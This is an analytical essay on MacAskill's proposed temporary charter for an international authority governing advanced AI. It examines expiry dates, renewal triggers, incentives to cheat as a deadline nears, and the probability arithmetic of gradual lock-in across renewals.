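MacAskill's five-year limit is shorter than the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25 years, but it could still be too long to bind an authority that controls advanced AI. Forethought suggests that a project on its way to becoming a de facto world government could quickly automate almost the whole economy, build an army and disarm its rivals without a fight. If that took two years, the other members would no longer be able to refuse the project's terms when the limit expired three years later.

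The clock might also start late, because AI that could speed up its own development would be extremely powerful well before it could do nearly every job more cheaply than a person. An expert committee also has to declare that AGI has arrived. The draft doesn't list choosing this committee among its major decisions, so the United States could perhaps appoint the members with its own 52 per cent, even though it would have the most to lose from an early declaration. The final date of 2045 limits the delay, but it is 19 years after the draft, the same term Jefferson proposed for a constitution.

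A better trigger would come earlier and would not depend on a single committee. For example, the charter could let any three members call the renewal conference once AI systems were doing most of the project's research. Members might call it too soon, but that would do far less harm than holding it after the balance of power was lost.

MacAskill's one-month convention deals with the problem of speed most directly, because AI progress would stop while delegates talked. It works only if the country that pauses is more than a month ahead. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would take about six months to catch up if the United States paused, so a month would use up about a sixth of the American lead. The plan also suits only some speeds of progress. The convention might not have started in time if AI went from human level to superintelligence in days, and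 ordinary diplomacy could probably cope if that took decades.

### If a lapse restarted the race

As an expiry date approached, members would have reason to resume the race the authority existed to stop. MacAskill compares a mutual slowdown to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking an agreement, though both do better if both keep it. He is fairly hopeful that the United States and China could cooperate, because spying would soon reveal any cheating and the two countries would face the same choice many times.

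An expiry date undermines that reasoning, because cooperation in a repeated dilemma depends on both sides expecting the dilemma to continue. Suppose restraint leaves each country 2 points a year better off than an open race, and a country that secretly breaks the agreement gains 4 points once, after which the race begins. If both countries think the agreement has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year, they expect it to last ten years on average, including the current one. Restraint is then worth 20 points, compared with 4 for cheating. If the chance falls to 40 per cent, restraint is worth about 3.3 points, which is less than the gain from cheating. Countries would start to cheat before the expiry date, once they thought renewal was less likely than not.

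The charter could prevent a race at the renewal date by letting only some of its parts lapse. The authority's leaders would lose their posts, emergency powers and right to deploy new systems on that date unless members renewed them. The limits on dangerous training and the tracking of chips would stay in force. Countries would then have no race to prepare for, and the pressure to reach a deal would fall on the leaders who wanted to stay.

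Inspections would also have to continue after the leaders had gone. When Russia ended the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, the sanctions stayed in force but became easier to break. Neither MacAskill's draft nor MIRI's contains a fallback of this kind, so it has yet to be worked out in detail for AI. Someone would have to direct the inspectors in the meantime. If these caretakers relied on the authority's AI, or could stay for as long as members disagreed, they might become the next entrenched leadership. They would be harder to entrench if they served a short term and came from governments that had opposed the old leaders as well as those that had supported them.

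Some promises between states may also need to outlast the renewal date. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that certain bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. If the United States and China each thought the other might win the race for AGI, both could prefer a guaranteed share of the future to a gamble on all of it. Once one of them had won, it would no longer want the deal, and a clause that reopened the deal after ten years would give it a chance to escape.

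This conflicts with MacAskill's advice to keep commitments temporary, and both positions have some merit. An expiry date is useful for decisions that people will make better when they know more, such as what rights to give AI systems, but harmful for promises meant to protect whoever turns out to be weaker. The article accepts that early deals could be foolish as well as permanent. It suggests requiring the parties to show that they understand the terms, capping the share of future resources they can stake, and allowing deals to be voided if they were clearly misconceived at the time. One reader replied that powerful parties have often broken such promises, and permanence on paper would not stop them.

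### If each term secured the next

In MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity, rulers use each secure term to obtain a longer one, and their control can deepen as well as lengthen. A group might at first secure only its hold on office and later start to fix particular laws or values, without ever having a grand plan. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology to keep a regime in place forever.

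If members have a 10 per cent chance of achieving real reform at every renewal, the chance of no reform in 50 renewals is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent. But if the authority uses each term to halve the chance of reform at the next renewal, the chance of no reform is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which levels off at about 81 per cent as renewals continue.

| Chance of reform at the first renewal | At each later renewal | No reform in three renewals | No reform in 50 renewals |
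|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Stays the same | 73% | 0.5% |
| 10% | Falls by a tenth | 75% | 36% |
| 10% | Halves | 83% | 81% |
| 40% | Halves | 43% | 39% |

Reform is bound to come eventually only if the chances at successive renewals add up to an unlimited total. A constant 10 per cent chance at each renewal meets this condition. If the chance starts at 10 per cent and halves at each renewal, the total is only 20 per cent, so a charter with a thousand renewal dates would offer hardly more hope of reform than one with five. About nine tenths of that total comes from the first three renewals.

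Longer terms are dangerous even if the chance of reform at each renewal stays the same, because members get fewer renewals. With a renewal every ten years, they get 50 chances in 500 years. If each term is twice as long as the last, the renewals fall in years 10, 30, 70, 150 and 310, and the next comes only in year 630. If each of those five renewals has a 10 per cent chance of producing reform, the probability of no reform in 500 years is 59 per cent. A charter could prevent this by forbidding members to lengthen the term, but only if they could not amend that clause as well.

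MacAskill also describes a good version of the same process. A country that would refuse a thirty-year pause in AI development might agree to a one-month pause, then find that it needed longer to think and extend the pause several times. Similarly, a temporary world constitution could become longer-lasting as people grew wiser. One reader, Jacob Watts, objected that a series of ever longer constitutions looks like a gradual slide into lock-in. He also noted that MacAskill's rulers want power throughout, while the good version requires people's aims to change, and it is less clear what would drive that change.

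From outside, an authority whose members freely renew its mandate might look much the same for several rounds as one whose members are losing the ability to refuse. In both cases, the authority asks for more time and gets it. Members could tell the difference by checking whether they could still refuse. Governments that had kept their own computers, advisers and chip supplies could later reverse an extension. If they lost more of these with each extension, they should expect their next vote to carry less weight than the last.

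The table's last row suggests that founders should focus on the first renewal. Raising the chance of reform there from 10 to 40 per cent raises the chance of ever achieving it from 19 to 61 per cent, even if the chance still halves at each later renewal. That would mean holding the first renewal while chip licences still worked and members could still manage without the authority, perhaps two or three years after it began. Members would by then have seen little of how the authority behaved and might renew it out of ignorance. They could reduce that risk by fixing the second renewal only a year or two after the first.
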